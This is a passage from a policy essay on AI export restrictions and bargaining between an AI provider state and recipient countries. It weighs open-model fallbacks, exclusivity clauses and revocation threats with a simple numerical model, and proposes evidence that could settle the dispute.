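Critics of closing off the alternatives point out that a state that cannot replace the provider's AI can lose it for reasons unrelated to frontier development, and that the provider can demand new concessions whenever it likes. On 17 June 2026, five days after the American cut-off, Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on why countries want control over their own AI. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a summary of the workshop by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reports that countries want domestic capacity, often based on open models, in case they lose access. Some also hope that control of minerals, energy or a large market will deter others from cutting them off, but few expect to become self-sufficient.

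In the earlier example, a recipient with no fallback gets 10 a year from the bargain and would stay for as little as 4, so the provider could exploit it by demanding concessions worth up to 6 a year without driving it to break out. If the recipient has a fallback worth 5, the provider can take only 1. A state with such a fallback would be unwise to sign an exclusivity clause that destroys the fallback, since the state might end up with 4 a year when it could have had 5 by staying outside. The provider might promise not to exploit its position, but the Stanford memo reports that many countries no longer regard the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that without trust they care more about mutual leverage than about assurances.

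Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, also object on grounds of fairness. They argue that sharing benefits can reproduce dependence, and that it already serves the rivalry between the United States and China much as foreign aid does. They compare this with global health, where poorer countries supply genetic material for research but usually don't get the resulting products in exchange. They want these countries to have access that neither the United States nor China controls, perhaps with a large market such as India demanding better terms. On this view, a weak threat of revocation is partly a good sign, because it means the recipient has become less dependent.

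Closing off the alternatives can also encourage self-reliance, which the provider wanted to avoid. Beijing's rejection of Nvidia's H20 chip is the clearest case. A smaller recipient might respond by hiring engineers and buying chips for a national model. It could describe this as insurance against revocation, and the provider would struggle to tell it from preparation for breakout.

People would also lose benefits if open models disappeared. The signatories of the July letter argue that open models let schools, start-ups and public bodies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices or depending on one supplier, and that outsiders can examine such models for weaknesses. Many of these companies sell chips or cloud services and would profit from cheap models, so their claims about safety call for caution. But Kazakhstan's language models support the argument about access. They exist because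 Meta published weights that Kazakh speakers could adapt, and a rule against such releases would have deprived them of those models whether or not their government had any interest in frontier AI.

### The case for a credible loss

Supporters of restrictions can accept much of this but still argue that a bargain without a penalty doesn't bind anyone. Appeals to shared danger may not make a state keep its promise. The Stanford memo notes that catastrophic risks from AI seem remote in much of the world compared with jobs and development, so a government may see a frontier project mainly as an opportunity.

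The argument is strongest for those who think breakout could be disastrous for everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* holds that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies a worldwide halt, and that superintelligent AI built anywhere would threaten every country. Someone who accepts this would see more expensive software and slower diffusion as small losses, but someone who thinks the risk is far smaller, or that a typical recipient could never reach the frontier, would not.

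The two sides disagree less when the fallback is moderately good. In the example, a fallback worth 5 protects the recipient from most exploitation and still leaves a loss of 50, more than the temptation of 40. The conflict begins when the fallback rises above 6. A provider could aim for a fallback below that level by letting recipients keep an older model for schools, clinics and routine administration, while reserving the newest models and large amounts of compute for states that keep the bargain. But it would have to guess the threshold, and it could not set the fallback's quality precisely while other developers kept publishing better models.

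A reliable provider also has less need to close off the alternatives. If the recipient must break out now or never, and expects a 10 percent chance each year of losing access even if it complies, the threat works only while the fallback is worth less than 2.4. If it expects no unjustified cut-offs, the threshold returns to 6. Washington could therefore gain as much by convincing recipients that it will not repeat the June order as by making their fallback much worse. It might let an independent body decide whether a state has broken the bargain, or promise compensation for an unjustified cut-off. Recipients would value such commitments because they would limit what a future president could do, but a president might refuse to make them for the same reason.

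### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would show what states do when a provider asks them to give up an alternative. If Kazakhstan leaves the Chinese organisation for little in return, or Singapore decides not to join, the fear that demanding exclusivity will drive countries away would look exaggerated. If Washington has to offer much more, or quietly tolerates membership of both, exclusivity is hard to secure. The size of any compensation would be more informative than the decision itself, since states lose so little by giving up membership.

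Researchers could use the November rule to test whether restrictions encourage self-reliance. They could compare how much Chinese cloud computing and hardware Thailand or Indonesia buys over the next two years with purchases in a similar country that does not need the new licences, such as the Philippines. They would have to allow for Huawei's shortage of Ascend chips, because a country may want the chips and be unable to get them. Orders, pilot projects and training programmes might show a change before deliveries do.

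China's final export rules could do the same for open models. If officials begin to refuse licences, how far the best open model lags a year later will show how well American and European developers fill the gap. If officials approve every release, the draft rules will have changed little for recipients that run their own copies.

To settle the central disagreement, somebody needs to measure how much a government loses by falling back on a downloaded model. A willing government could run a few ministries on one for three months, with no foreign cloud services, and record which work slowed down, what the move cost and what staff could no longer do. If the loss is small, providers would have to go very far in closing off alternatives before the threat of revocation deterred anyone, and the case for offering compute or money would be stronger. If it is large, the provider still has leverage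 and could let recipients keep their fallback. Governments may prefer to keep the results secret, since publishing a large loss would show the provider how much it could demand.
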